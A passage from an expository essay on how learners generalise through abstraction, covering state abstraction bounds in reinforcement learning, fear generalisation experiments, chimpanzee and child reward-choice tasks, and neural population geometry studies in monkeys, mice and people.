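This comparison assumes that the second learner already knows which feature matters. If it knows only that exactly one of the ten features matters, it can quickly find out which. After ten meals, the chance that any of the nine irrelevant features still fits all the results is under 2 per cent. But there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible ways to divide the appearances into good and bad. If the learner allows for all of them, then for any mushroom it hasn't tasted, half of the divisions that fit its experience make the mushroom good and half make it bad, so its experience gives no guidance about new appearances. To transfer what it has learned, the learner needs some reason, before the next meal, to expect certain features to matter.

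Now suppose the forager stops eating mushrooms and collects them for dye. A mushroom with orange gills is worth 5, and any other is worth -5 because collecting it wastes effort. Half the mushrooms in each of her two categories have orange gills, so both categories average 0. More experience won't help, because she can't tell from "cup" or "no cup" which mushrooms to pick. The best she can do is average 0 per mushroom, while someone who looks at the gills can average 2.5.

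### Which differences can a learner ignore?

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman set out five conditions under which a learner might merge two states. Abel builds on their list, which runs from the strictest condition to the loosest:

1. Each action brings the same reward and the same chances of moving to each abstract state.
2. Each action has the same value, whatever policy the learner follows afterwards.
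3. Each action has the same value if the learner behaves optimally afterwards.
4. The best action is the same and has the same value.
5. The best action is the same.

Abel's simplest example is a corridor with an exit at the far end. A learner whose goal is to reach the exit can ignore its left-right position, so a corridor 5 squares wide and 100 long has 100 abstract states instead of 500.

Li and colleagues proved that the best policy for the abstract problem is also best for the original one under the first four conditions, but may not be when the merged states share only a best action. For example, suppose two rooms each have a chest, one with 100 coins and the other with 1. Opening the chest is the best action in both rooms, so the learner merges them into "room with a chest". At the fork that leads to the rooms, 2 coins lie on the path to the poorer one. The learner now treats both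 paths as leading to the same place, so it takes the one with the 2 coins and ends up with 3 coins instead of 100.

Abel's summary of the types nevertheless lists the loss for this loosest condition as zero. The two statements are compatible because he measures loss by the best policy the learner could express with its categories. "Take the other path, then open the chest" is such a policy, but a learner that computes values from merged rooms has no way to discover it. Categories that are good enough for carrying out a known plan may be too coarse for working one out.

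Exact equality is often too strict to be useful. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, Abel found that no two states had identical values, so exact grouping merged nothing. He therefore let states share a group if the values of each action under optimal behaviour differed by at most ε. If the largest possible reward is 1, the loss then obeys

V*(s) − V_φ(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

where V_φ is the value of the policy that the learner gets by solving the abstract problem.

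The proof adds up errors in three stages. Merging states can shift a value by up to ε at each step, and these shifts total at most ε/(1 − γ) over the whole discounted future. The learner can then overvalue a poor action by that amount and undervalue the best action by the same amount, so one wrong choice loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The learner could make such a mistake at every step, which multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − γ) again, to 2ε/(1 − γ)².

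With γ = 0.9, a policy's total reward is at most 10, and ε = 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 2. With γ = 0.99, the maximum reward is 100, but the same ε gives a bound of 200, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds that maximum. A learner that gives more weight to distant rewards therefore needs much finer categories to get a useful guarantee.

The bound covers the worst case, and in Abel's experiments the actual loss of reward depended on the task. In a simulated taxi problem, he could merge some states without losing reward when ε was between 0.02 and 0.025. With coarser groups the driver did much worse, and Abel attributes this to losing information needed to complete a trip and earn any reward. In the random problem, where many policies were nearly as good as the best one, reward declined gradually.

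There is also something circular about grouping states by their optimal values, since a learner that knows those values has already solved the problem. The savings have to come from later tasks. Abel models this by drawing tasks at random from a fixed collection and merging two states if doing so is safe in nearly all tasks, with exceptions making up a fraction of about δ. The expected loss is then at most

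(1 − 3δ)τ + 3δV_max

where τ is the bound for a single task and V_max is the most that a policy could earn. For δ = 0.1 and a margin of error of 0.05, his formula asks for about 1,200 solved tasks, and the guarantee still allows a loss of more than 30 per cent of V_max unless τ is zero. Abel says that the bound is loose and that actual losses are likely to be lower.

For the forager, this means gill colour is worth remembering if she gathers dye often enough. If dye makes up less than δ of her tasks, she may still forget gill colour, and the guarantee doesn't cover goals from outside the collection.

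### Choosing how much detail to keep

Since more categories cost effort and fewer categories cost reward, Abel treats the choice as a rate-distortion problem, with lost reward as the distortion. He looks for the φ that minimises

number of abstract states + β × average reward lost compared with an expert

where β sets how much the reward matters. This is hard to minimise directly, so his algorithm works on an upper limit built from the number of bits in the abstract states and the mismatch between the learner's actions and the expert's.

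He tested it on an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls into four rooms, with a reward in the far corner. At β = 0, the algorithm usually merged everything into a single state, and the learner earned about 0.45 less than the expert. Two abstract states were nearly enough to match the expert. At β = 1, there were four, which roughly grouped the squares by the direction the expert moves. Higher values of β produced many more states without improving performance. These categories depend on what the expert does in each square, so a learner can form them only if it has an expert to copy. They also come close to the loosest of the five conditions, the one that caused the mistake with the two chests.

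Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, consider a learner that has no expert and can't learn everything about its environment. In their example, many small tasks run side by side, and the nth yields a reward of at most 1/n per step. The first ten tasks together can yield about 2.9 per step, but the hundredth can yield only 0.01. A standard algorithm keeps exploring until it has learned them all. Their algorithm uses rate-distortion theory and its current beliefs to choose a simplified model that is good enough for making decisions, then tries to learn that model. The target changes as the algorithm's beliefs change. They prove a limit on how much reward the learner loses while learning.

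Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, asks when a learner should replace coarse categories with finer ones. He shows that the error in its values is at most

(learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The learning error measures how far the learner is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error measures how much the simplification distorts the original problem. More practice with the same categories helps while the learning error is larger. Once the two errors are about equal, further practice helps little, and the learner should switch to finer categories.

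Rosas's method groups actions as well as states. When someone walks, "move the free leg forward" means moving the right leg at one moment and the left leg at the next. The two commands do the same job in different states, so a scheme that only merges states would miss what they share.

He tried the method on three small problems: the four rooms, a taxi problem, and a grid called DoorKey, in which the learner must fetch a key before it can open a door. The table gives the share of state-action pairs that remained effectively distinct when the learner first reached optimal performance, and the share left by an exact method that merges only fully equivalent pairs.

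| Task | State-action pairs | Left by exact merging | Left by adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Rooms | 1,664 | 95.2% | 31.8% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| DoorKey | 1,165 | 20.1% | 13.3% |

In Four Rooms, most of the saving came from merging states. In Taxi it came mainly from merging actions, and in DoorKey both contributed. Exact merging is harder because it preserves the value of every action, including bad ones, while the adaptive method only had to support one good policy. In a fourth problem, a learner kept a ring of two to seven computers running by rebooting those that failed. As the ring grew, the learner needed a smaller share of the detail for near-optimal performance. Its categories mostly reflected local patterns of failure.

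These problems are small enough for a computer to list every state, and the method plans with a full model of the task. In the harder case, which Rosas leaves for future work, a learner has to estimate both errors from experience.

### Fear that spreads by likeness and by kind

People and animals also apply learned values to new things, and researchers first studied this by varying how similar the new thing was to the old one. *Generalization of fear-potentiated startle in the presence of auditory cues* (2014) describes the usual result, a *generalisation gradient*, in which fear is strongest for the stimulus that came with something unpleasant and weakens as other stimuli become less similar to it. In *A parametric study of fear generalization to faces and non-face objects* (2014), researchers trained 47 people to fear one picture and not another. The average skin conductance response, which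 rises when people sweat, was 0.40 microsiemens to the feared picture and 0.16 to the safe one. The response to blends of the two pictures depended on where the blend lay in the series between them, and the researchers detected no difference between faces and other objects.

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard argued that such gradients follow a single law. He collected results from people and pigeons, for stimuli that included colours, shapes and speech sounds, and found that the tendency to generalise falls off exponentially:

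g(d) = e^(−kd)

Here k sets how steeply the curve falls, and d is the distance between two stimuli on a map that places them closer together the more readily the subject treats one as the other. Physical distance doesn't give such a regular curve.

Shepard's explanation starts from categories. A forager who falls ill after eating a mushroom can assume some range of similar mushrooms will have the same effect, but she doesn't know how wide the range is or where its edges are. Suppose mushrooms vary along one dimension and the range is equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 units wide. If the range has width s and includes the mushroom she ate, the chance that it also includes one at distance d is 1 − d/s, or zero if d is greater than s. Averaged over the three widths, the chance is 0.69 at distance 1, 0.39 at distance 2, 0.25 at distance 3 and 0.11 at distance 4. The chance falls steeply at first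 and then more slowly. With a smooth spread of possible widths, it approximates exponential decay.

On this account, similarity matters because the learner doesn't know where the category ends. If she already knows which things belong together, she should expect all of them to be dangerous, however different they look. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths developed the argument in this direction in 2001 by replacing Shepard's ranges with categories of any form.

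Clinical fears sometimes spread this way. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* (2019) gives the example of someone who has been trapped in a lift and comes to fear aeroplanes and crowds, which don't look like lifts but are also hard to get out of.

In 2012, Joseph Dunsmoor, Alex Martin and Kevin LaBar studied this kind of learning in the laboratory. They showed people pictures of many different animals and tools, and gave shocks with some of the pictures from one of the two categories. People came to expect shocks with any picture from that category, including ones they hadn't seen before. In 2014, Dunsmoor and Gregory Murphy found that fear learned from typical mammals spread to unusual ones, but not the other way around. *The effect of typicality training on costly safety behavior generalization* (2024) describes further experiments in which fear spread to new members of a category,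 even though those members had never come with a shock.

With familiar categories, a learned value could spread because the members look alike. Animals, for instance, look more like one another than like hammers. Vervoort and colleagues avoided this problem in *Generalization of Human Fear Acquisition and Extinction* (2014) by creating new categories from arbitrary figures that had nothing in common except that people had learned to group them. People first learned two categories of four figures by matching which ones went together. They then repeatedly saw one figure from the first category with shocks and, equally often, one from the second without shocks. Afterwards, they expected shocks from all the members of the first category and sweated more when they saw them than when they saw members of the second.

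Vervoort and colleagues then tried to undo the fear. When they repeatedly showed the figure that had come with shocks, but now without a shock, people's expectation of shocks fell for the whole category. Repeatedly showing another member of the category without a shock did much less to reduce fear of the original figure. Skin conductance partly supported this result. In an analysis of 27 people, the original figure produced a weaker response in those who had repeatedly seen it without shocks than in those who had seen the other member that way. But the broader pattern in people's expectations was not statistically significant in their skin conductance.

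If a learner had a single value for each abstract state, safe experiences with any member would have lowered the value for all of them by the same amount. Instead, people seem to remember the particular figure that came with the shock and also hold an expectation for its category. This is useful because the forager wouldn't retry the mushroom that made her ill just because another one with a cup-shaped base was harmless.

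Value can also spread between things that don't look alike. In 2012 Elliott Wimmer and Daphna Shohamy showed people pairs of pictures, one picture after the other, and later let them win money with the second picture of some pairs. People then chose between first pictures, none of which had earned them anything. Many favoured those whose partners had won them money, though the strength of this preference varied. Because the pictures were linked by an earlier pairing, the result doesn't show that value spreads through a category.

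### When a symbol changes the choice

Sometimes a learned value leads to a worse choice. In 1995 Sally Boysen and Gary Berntson offered chimpanzees two dishes with different amounts of sweets. The dish a chimpanzee pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and the one who pointed received the other dish. Pointing to the smaller amount would have gotten them more sweets, but they kept pointing to the larger amount, although they saw the result every time.

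These chimpanzees had learned what Arabic numerals stand for. When Boysen and Berntson put numerals in the dishes instead of sweets, the chimpanzees immediately chose the smaller number and so received the larger reward. When the sweets came back, the chimpanzees went back to choosing the larger amount. Boysen and colleagues reported in 1996 that five chimpanzees with number training showed the same difference between sweets and numerals.

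Because the same animals switched back and forth, differences in intelligence or training can't explain the result. They knew the rule well enough to follow it with numerals, but the sight of the sweets overrode it. A numeral represents the quantity without the features of food that make a chimpanzee reach for it. The symbol therefore helps by preventing a learned value from influencing the choice, unlike the categories in the fear experiments, which cause a learned value to influence the response.

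Stephanie Carlson, Angela Davis and Jamie Leach gave a similar task to preschool children in 2005. Each child pointed to one of two piles of treats. A puppet got that pile, and the child got the other. Three-year-olds often pointed to the larger pile, and four-year-olds did better at choosing the smaller one. The researchers then tested three-year-olds with stand-ins for the treats: pebbles, dots, or a picture of a mouse for the small amount and an elephant for the large one. The children did better the less the stand-ins resembled the treats, and they did best with the mouse and the elephant. Unlike the chimpanzees with their numerals, the children needed only a brief explanation of what the pictures meant.

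But apes can solve the task with real food. Petra Vlamings, Jana Uher and Josep Call tested chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans in 2006, and some individuals of each species learned to choose the smaller amount. The apes did better when the experimenters covered the food, even though no symbol replaced it, so part of the benefit of numerals may come from removing the food from view.

That can't easily explain the children's results, because pebbles hide the treats as completely as an elephant symbol does. But the pebbles still show a larger and a smaller pile, and children may be drawn to the sight of more of something as well as to the sight of food. A symbol helps because it can remove both cues while still letting the child know which amount is which.

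### Matching relations with and without tokens

Symbols may also help an animal notice what two situations have in common. In a relational matching task, an animal might see two cups and have to choose between a pair of locks and a pair made up of a shoe and a brush. The locks are correct because, like the cups, they are identical. If the animal sees a cup and a spoon instead, the shoe and brush are correct because they differ. The objects in the choices don't resemble those in the first pair, so the animal has to match the relation within each pair.

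The psychologist David Premack had found that chimpanzees with language training could match pairs by whether their objects were the same or different, and that other chimpanzees could not. Roger Thompson, David Oden and Boysen showed in 1997 that language training was unnecessary. They tested three chimpanzees without it that had learned to use one token for a pair of identical objects and another for a pair of different ones. These three did as well on the matching task as Sarah, a chimpanzee with extensive language training. The researchers rewarded every choice during the test, right or wrong, so the rewards couldn't have taught the animals the correct answers.

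A token could help by turning a difficult comparison into an easy one. If two cups bring to mind the token for "same", and two locks do too, the chimpanzee only has to match that token with itself. Earlier work by Oden, Thompson and Premack suggests that chimpanzees can notice relations without tokens, even when they can't use them to choose a match. Infant chimpanzees with no token training handled a new pair of objects more when the relation between the objects differed from that in the previous pair, but they failed when a task required them to match relations.

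Baboons later learned the task without tokens. In 2011 Joël Fagot and Thompson reported that 6 of 29 baboons learned to match relations between pairs of shapes on a touchscreen after many thousands of trials, and could then do it with new shapes. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues found that hooded crows trained only to match items by colour, shape or number could also match relations.

Symbols are therefore not necessary for choosing the smaller amount or for matching relations. The evidence that they help is strongest for choosing between amounts, where the same chimpanzees succeeded with numerals and failed with sweets. It is weaker for matching relations because only a few chimpanzees had learned tokens, and they had not been randomly chosen for that training. The training also took a long time, so their success without further practice can't be compared directly with the baboons' thousands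 of trials. A fairer test would randomly assign animals of one species to train with tokens or to spend equally long on similar problems without them, and then count how many in each group could match relations between objects they had never seen.

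## What does an abstract representation look like in a brain?

People who learned to fear one figure in a category also came to expect shocks from the others, but their ratings and sweating don't show how their brains linked the figures. A brain could represent the category in one form that all its members share, or it could store a separate expectation for each member. Neuroscientists investigate this by recording from many neurons and comparing their activity across situations. In monkeys, mice and people, they have found patterns that would let a lesson from one situation apply to another, but they have much less evidence that brains use the patterns this way.

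### Activity as a point in space

A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, and its firing rate is the number of pulses per second. A researcher who records two neurons while a monkey looks at a picture can plot their firing rates as a point on a graph with one axis per neuron. A hundred neurons give a space with a hundred axes, where distances and angles work as they do on paper. A linear decoder, such as the probes researchers use on language models, divides this space with a flat boundary, which is a line for two neurons and a plane for three.

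Suppose a monkey sees a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. The table shows firing rates in three imaginary brains.

| Picture | Grid (2 neurons) | Scattered (4 neurons) | Bent grid (3 neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2, 2 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Blue square | 8, 2 | 0, 8, 0, 0 | 8, 2, 3 |
| Red circle | 2, 8 | 0, 0, 8, 0 | 2, 8, 3 |
| Blue circle | 8, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 8, 8, 0 |

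A linear decoder fitted to all four pictures can read colour from any of these brains. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) used three measures to tell the brains apart.

The first is cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP), which is a decoder's accuracy on conditions left out of its fitting, averaged over the possible choices of those conditions. A colour decoder fitted to the two squares in the grid puts its boundary where the first neuron fires at 5. The same boundary classifies both circles correctly, so CCGP for colour is 100 per cent. In the scattered brain, a decoder fitted to the squares compares the first neuron's firing with the second's. Neither neuron fires for circles, so the decoder performs at chance and CCGP is 50 per cent.

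The *parallelism score* measures whether a change in colour moves the activity in the same direction for each shape. It is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. In the grid, going from red to blue adds 6 to the first neuron's rate for both squares and circles, so the score is 1. In the scattered brain, the score is 0 because the change involves different neurons for each shape. When the conditions can be paired in several ways, Bernardi and colleagues take the highest score.

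*Shattering dimensionality* is the average accuracy of linear decoders over every way of dividing the conditions into two equal groups. There are three ways to divide the four pictures: by colour, by shape, or into red square and blue circle against blue square and red circle. The last division follows an *exclusive-or* (XOR) rule, because a picture belongs to the second group if it is blue or a circle but not both. In the grid, the members of each XOR group are at opposite corners, so a straight line can put at most three of the four pictures on the correct side. Shattering dimensionality is therefore at most 0.92, the average of 1, 1 and 0.75. In the scattered brain it is 1, because a decoder can separate any two pictures from the other two.

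With a scattered code, a linear decoder can learn any rule, but what it learns about squares doesn't help with circles. Learning transfers well with a grid, though there are some rules the same decoder can't learn. The gap between the dimensions the two codes need grows quickly with the number of features. The ten yes-or-no features in the earlier mushroom example give 1,024 possible appearances. A grid can hold them in 10 dimensions, but a code that lets a linear decoder separate every possible grouping needs 1,023. Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022), in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, found a related trade-off in artificial networks, where high-dimensional "lazy" solutions are quick to learn and structured "rich" ones are more robust.

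The bent grid has much of both properties. Its third neuron fires only for the blue square and the red circle, so that neuron alone separates the XOR groups. A colour decoder fitted to the squares still classifies both circles correctly, even though the parallelism score has fallen to 0.6. If the third neuron fired at 6 instead of 3, the decoder would classify the circles at chance. In simulations, Bernardi and colleagues found a wide range of such distortions that kept both CCGP and shattering dimensionality high.

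### A context that the monkeys couldn't see

Bernardi and colleagues trained two monkeys to respond to four images by either releasing a button or continuing to hold it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a drink. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules changed without warning. The correct response switched for every image, and the reward switched for two of them. The task alternated between these two sets of rules, or contexts, many times.

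After a switch, the monkeys usually got the first image wrong. They then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen since the switch, so they had inferred from one changed rule that the others had changed too. In the trials the researchers analysed, nothing on the screen identified the context. The only thing that trials in the same context had in common was that they tended to occur close together in time.

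The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, and in two parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two equal groups in 35 ways. Using activity from just before the next image could affect the neurons, ordinary decoders could tell the two groups apart for most of the 35 divisions, but few divisions had a CCGP above chance. CCGP was above chance for context and the previous trial's reward in all three regions. For the monkey's previous action, it was above chance in both prefrontal areas but not in the hippocampus, although an ordinary decoder could read the action there.

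These regions resembled the bent grid more than the flat one. Their shattering dimensionality was between 0.70 and 0.75, higher than that of simulated flat grids with the same CCGP.

Accurate decoding of context is not enough to show that its representation is abstract. In the anterior cingulate cortex, a prefrontal area, ordinary decoding of context was about 90 per cent accurate before the image appeared, and CCGP was about 80 per cent. In the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, ordinary decoding was also about 90 per cent accurate after the image appeared, but CCGP was at chance, so the information about context did not transfer between conditions. It had transferred before the image appeared, which shows that the arrangement can change within a trial. One possible reason is that the monkey has to combine context with the image to choose a response, and this mixing may spread the points out.

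The monkeys had seen all eight conditions many times, so the result doesn't show how their neurons would respond to an unfamiliar one. Bernardi and colleagues assume that if a code generalises to conditions new to the decoder, it will also generalise to conditions new to the animal, provided these are not too different from familiar ones. They also point out that a monkey could infer the new rules from a large memorised table of trial sequences, without any abstract representation of context.

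### Learning a rule from scratch

Those recordings began after the monkeys had mastered the task. To see how the arrangement develops, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, recorded two macaques from their first session on a new task. The monkeys saw a blue or green circle followed by a square or diamond. Only blue with square and green with diamond led to a reward. This is an XOR rule, so neither the colour nor the shape alone predicts the reward. The shapes could also be narrow or wide, but width did not affect the reward.

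The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the centre of the screen, and looking away ended the trial early. The researchers measured learning by how much more often the monkeys looked away when no reward was coming. This difference grew over the sessions.

In the first experiment, the researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons. Early in learning, decoders could read colour, shape and the XOR combination, which predicted the reward. Individual neurons responded to mixtures of the three that the researchers could not distinguish from random mixtures. By the last quarter of the sessions, decoders read colour, shape and width less accurately, but read the XOR combination as well as before. Shattering dimensionality had also fallen, and a larger share of the neurons' selectivity was for the XOR combination.

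Wójcik and colleagues compared their recordings with two simple models. In the first, neurons respond to random mixtures of all the variables. In the second, neurons solve the task with the least total firing by responding only to the variable that matters. The recordings were close to the first model at the start and moved towards the second.

The XOR result could also reflect the expectation of a reward, because the XOR combination determined whether a reward was coming. A neuron that signalled upcoming juice would therefore appear to represent the rule abstractly. The researchers found a similar change in older recordings from four monkeys that had learned to judge whether two shapes matched. Those monkeys were rewarded for correct answers whether or not the shapes matched, so expecting a reward could not explain that result.

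To deal with the same problem in a second experiment, the researchers introduced two new colours, pink and khaki. One worked like blue and the other like green. They mixed trials using the old and new colours, so they could analyse activity after the colour appeared but before the shape did, when the monkeys could not yet know whether a reward was coming. At first, a neuron's preference between blue and green did not predict its preference between pink and khaki (the correlation was −0.15, not distinguishable from zero), but by the end the correlation was 0.37. A decoder fitted to one pair of colours also got better at classifying the other pair, until it did about as well as one fitted to that pair directly.

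Ordinary decoding of which rule the colour signalled was about equally accurate early and late in learning, so the information was there from the beginning. Learning brought the old and new colours onto a shared axis. The monkeys also began selectively ending unrewarded trials earlier in training with the new colours than with the original ones, as expected if they were using what they already knew. But this doesn't show that the shared axis helped them, because the advantage appeared in the first three sessions, while the neurons aligned over weeks. The XOR code did carry over from the start, perhaps because the shapes were the same or because it partly reflected expected reward.

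The low dimensionality at the end of this experiment seems to conflict with the high dimensionality in Bernardi and colleagues' well-trained monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that training explains the difference. Their monkeys learned one unchanging rule, so they didn't need to keep track of anything else. In tasks that alternate between blocks, information that is useless now may matter again in a few minutes. This explanation remains a guess, because each study used only two monkeys and the tasks differed in many other ways. Wójcik and colleagues also moved their electrodes before every session to sample new neurons, so their results describe how the population changed but can't show how any single neuron did.

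### The same structure in a different place

A stricter test of abstraction keeps the structure of a problem and changes almost everything else. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, gave mice ten problems on a wall of holes. A mouse poked its nose into one hole to start a trial, then chose between two others, one of which was more likely to give a reward. Once the mouse usually chose the better hole, the other one became better. These rules were the same in every problem, but the positions of the holes changed.

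In the early problems, the mice needed many reversals to learn the new sequence of pokes, but by the end of training they learned it within one. The researchers then recorded 556 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of four mice and 345 in the hippocampus of three others, while each mouse worked through up to three layouts in a session. They designed the layouts so that the same hole sometimes kept its role and sometimes changed it, for example from being one of the choices to starting the trial.

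Many prefrontal neurons fired according to a hole's job. One fired at the starting hole in every layout, wherever that hole was, and another fired at both choice holes. Hippocampal neurons depended more on the particular hole and layout. Some fired at one hole whatever its job was, and others fired at a hole in one layout but not in another. The two regions differed only in degree, since some hippocampal neurons also responded to a hole's job and some prefrontal neurons responded to its location. Samborska and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex represents what the problems have in common and the hippocampus links this to the current situation.

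The monkey results fit that division less well, because the monkeys' hippocampus represented context abstractly. But the monkeys saw the same four images in both contexts, while the mice had to apply what they had learned in new places, so a region could pass one test and fail the other.

In *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar division in people. Over three days, participants learned two different sets of pairings among the same 17 objects. Each set formed a network, and the two networks had the same shape, but the objects occupied different positions in them. A ring in one network might be in the same position as a bed in the other. Nobody told the participants that the pairings formed networks.

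The researchers then scanned 22 people twice, at least a day apart. They relied on *repetition suppression*, the tendency of a brain region to respond less when it represents the current item as similar to the previous one. When the task switched between networks, they compared the new object's position with the previous object's position on the other network. If a region responded less when these positions were close, it was tracking position in the shared structure and not the objects themselves.

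The medial prefrontal cortex showed this pattern mainly in the second scan, although participants had no more training between the scans. This suggests that the abstract map took days to form. A separate analysis of activity patterns gave the same result, but it isn't fully independent confirmation because the researchers chose which area to analyze using the change they had already found in the same scans. They didn't test whether people with a stronger map would learn a third network of the same shape faster.

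### One map for several positions

People can also apply what they know about their own position to someone else's. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 hippocampal neurons from 21 patients playing a video game. The player used a joystick to chase one of two fleeing prey, shown as squares, and in some versions a predator chased the player. Many neurons responded to the positions of more than one among the player, prey and predator, but the patterns for each were largely separate. The ten directions of neural activity that captured 71 per cent of the variation in the code for the player's own position captured only 12 per cent of the variation for the prey that the player caught.

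The researchers fitted a decoder to tell from brain activity whether the player was on the left or right of the screen, then applied it to activity sorted by another position. They did the same with decoders fitted to the position of the prey the player caught and to where the player was looking.

| Fitted to | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Caught prey | 0.73 |
| Player | Other prey | 0.32 |
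| Caught prey | Other prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Player | 0.79 |
| Gaze | Caught prey | 0.62 |
| Gaze | Other prey | 0.44 (not significant) |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the decoder for gaze failed to generalise to the prey that the player didn't catch. There was too little data to test the predator. The scores of 0.32 and 0.26 are well below chance, so the decoder was consistently reversed, usually answering "left" when that prey was on the right. Chericoni and colleagues count this as generalisation along an inverted axis. The relation between the codes is not random, but a part of the brain that applied the player's rule unchanged would be wrong most of the time, so it would need a way to determine when to reverse the answer.

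Correlations between the positions of the player and the prey could produce some of these results. A player who is about to catch one prey is near it and may be on the opposite side of the screen from the other. In that case, neurons that tracked only the player would give high scores for the caught prey and reversed scores for the other one. Chericoni and colleagues fitted each neuron's responses to the several positions together, which helps to separate their effects, but the decoders used firing rates sorted by one position at a time. An experiment that moved the prey independently of the player would show whether these correlations explain the results.

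### Four properties in one formula

CCGP tells a researcher whether a code generalises but not why. Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derived a formula that predicts the errors of a simple decoder from four properties of the activity. They imagine stimuli that vary in a few underlying ways, such as size and position, and many tasks that each divide the stimuli by some combination of these variables. The decoder learns from *p* examples by comparing the average activity for the two groups. Its average error over all the tasks is

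E = (1/π) arctan √( π/(2pc²D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1 )

The four properties are:

- *c*, how strongly the neurons' activity varies with the underlying variables
- *D*, how many dimensions the activity effectively occupies
- *f*, how well the code keeps the variables apart, with each along its own direction and given equal weight
- *s*, how well it keeps random variation out of those directions

Increasing any of the four reduces the error. Only the term with *c* and *D* shrinks as the number of examples grows, so if a code mixes up its variables, some error remains however many examples there are. For a code with no noise (1/*s* = 0), perfectly separated variables (*f* = 1) and *c*²*D* = 0.5, the error is about 16 per cent after 10 examples and 2 per cent after 1,000. If *f* falls to 0.8 and *c*²*D* to 0.4, the error is about 22 per cent after 10 examples and still about 15 per cent after 1,000.

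The best code also changes with experience. If ω is how much a variable varies among the stimuli, the best code gives that variable a share of the neural activity proportional to

ω / (2pω + πΩ)

where Ω is the sum of ω over all the variables. Variables that vary more are more useful for the average task. If one variable has ω = 9 and another has ω = 1, the best code gives the first nearly five times as much of the variation in activity after 2 examples, but only about 1.1 times as much after 100. A learner with little experience should therefore concentrate on a few informative features and add the rest later. John (2026), in *How the Brain and AI Reuse Old Knowledge in New Situations*, an article from Harvard's Kempner Institute, presents this as the study's key insight about learning.

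The proof assumes that the activity and the variables follow bell-shaped distributions, so Wakhloo and colleagues tested the formula on data that don't meet this assumption. In an artificial network that locates parts of a mouse's body in photographs, its predictions were slightly off but tracked the differences in error almost perfectly (R² = 0.988). The formula also predicted the errors of decoders applied to recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys.

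Wakhloo and colleagues then looked at recordings from eight rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a maze over eight sessions. During the first four sessions, the rats improved quickly, and their overall neural activity came to occupy fewer dimensions, while the part that carried information about position and speed came to occupy more. Afterwards, overall dimensionality rose and single neurons became less closely tied to position and speed, as the theory predicts for a code that is already good. The researchers advise caution about these trends because the recordings often combined several neurons in one signal.

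The theory can be reconciled with Wójcik and colleagues' finding that dimensionality fell with learning. The formula averages over tasks that use every variable, so each variable eventually becomes worth representing, whereas only one combination of variables mattered in the XOR task. The rat results suggest that a brain can drop irrelevant activity and still add detail about what it needs.

The formula covers a narrower kind of generalisation than CCGP does. It applies when the decoder is tested on new stimuli from the same distribution as its training examples. Wakhloo and colleagues leave test stimuli that differ systematically from the training examples to future work. A brain could therefore score well by this formula and still fail in an unfamiliar kind of situation.

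### Does the brain use these codes?

Baram and colleagues found a mismatch between what a brain region represented and what people did. In the second scan, activity in the participants' left medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, reflected distances on the currently irrelevant network. The researchers could no longer detect distances on the relevant network in that region. Yet the participants did better at the task than in the first scan, and over both scans the relevant network affected their choices about ten times as strongly as the irrelevant one.

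The best evidence that the monkeys use the abstract representation comes from their mistakes. Bernardi and colleagues found that CCGP for context was 7 to 11 percentage points lower before errors than before correct responses, depending on the region. Ordinary decoding was also 5 to 7 points lower, but its estimates were about three times as uncertain. Because this difference was not significant, they concluded that performance was related to the geometry in particular. But in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the two drops were almost the same size, 6.9 points for CCGP and 6.3 for decoding. The data therefore link a weaker context code to errors but can't show that the code's arrangement matters more than the amount of information in it. Distraction might also weaken the code and cause errors separately.

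The recordings from mice can't settle the question either, because Samborska and colleagues made them after the animals had stopped improving from one problem to the next. The recordings show that prefrontal neurons keep the same roles across problems in experienced mice, but not that this began when the mice started to transfer what they knew.

None of these studies changed the neural activity, which would directly test whether the context axis guides a monkey's choices. If it does, pushing the activity along the axis should make the monkey follow the other set of rules for all four images, including any that the researchers left out when they located the axis.

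## Do neural networks separate roles from the things that fill them?

Researchers can test a language model by changing its activity directly, which the brain studies did not do. Several groups have done this to look for a code in which the same filler can occupy different roles, which Fodor and Pylyshyn thought networks lacked. They found such codes in many networks, and editing the codes usually changed the output as expected. The further claim that networks run symbolic algorithms has less support, because the tests use short artificial tasks and look for structures that the researchers chose in advance.

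### Binding by multiplication

Suppose a network represents a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words. If "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (3, 1) and "chase" is (0, 4), then "cats chase dogs" is (4, 7). But "dogs chase cats" is also (4, 7), because the order of addition doesn't change the sum. The *binding problem* is how a network can record which word is the subject and which is the object, as well as which words are present.

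A network could use one vector for cats as subjects and an unrelated one for cats as objects. It would then need a separate vector for every word in every position, and what it learned about cats as subjects would not carry over to cats as objects. Fodor and Pylyshyn described the same defect with the example of John-as-lover and John-as-beloved.

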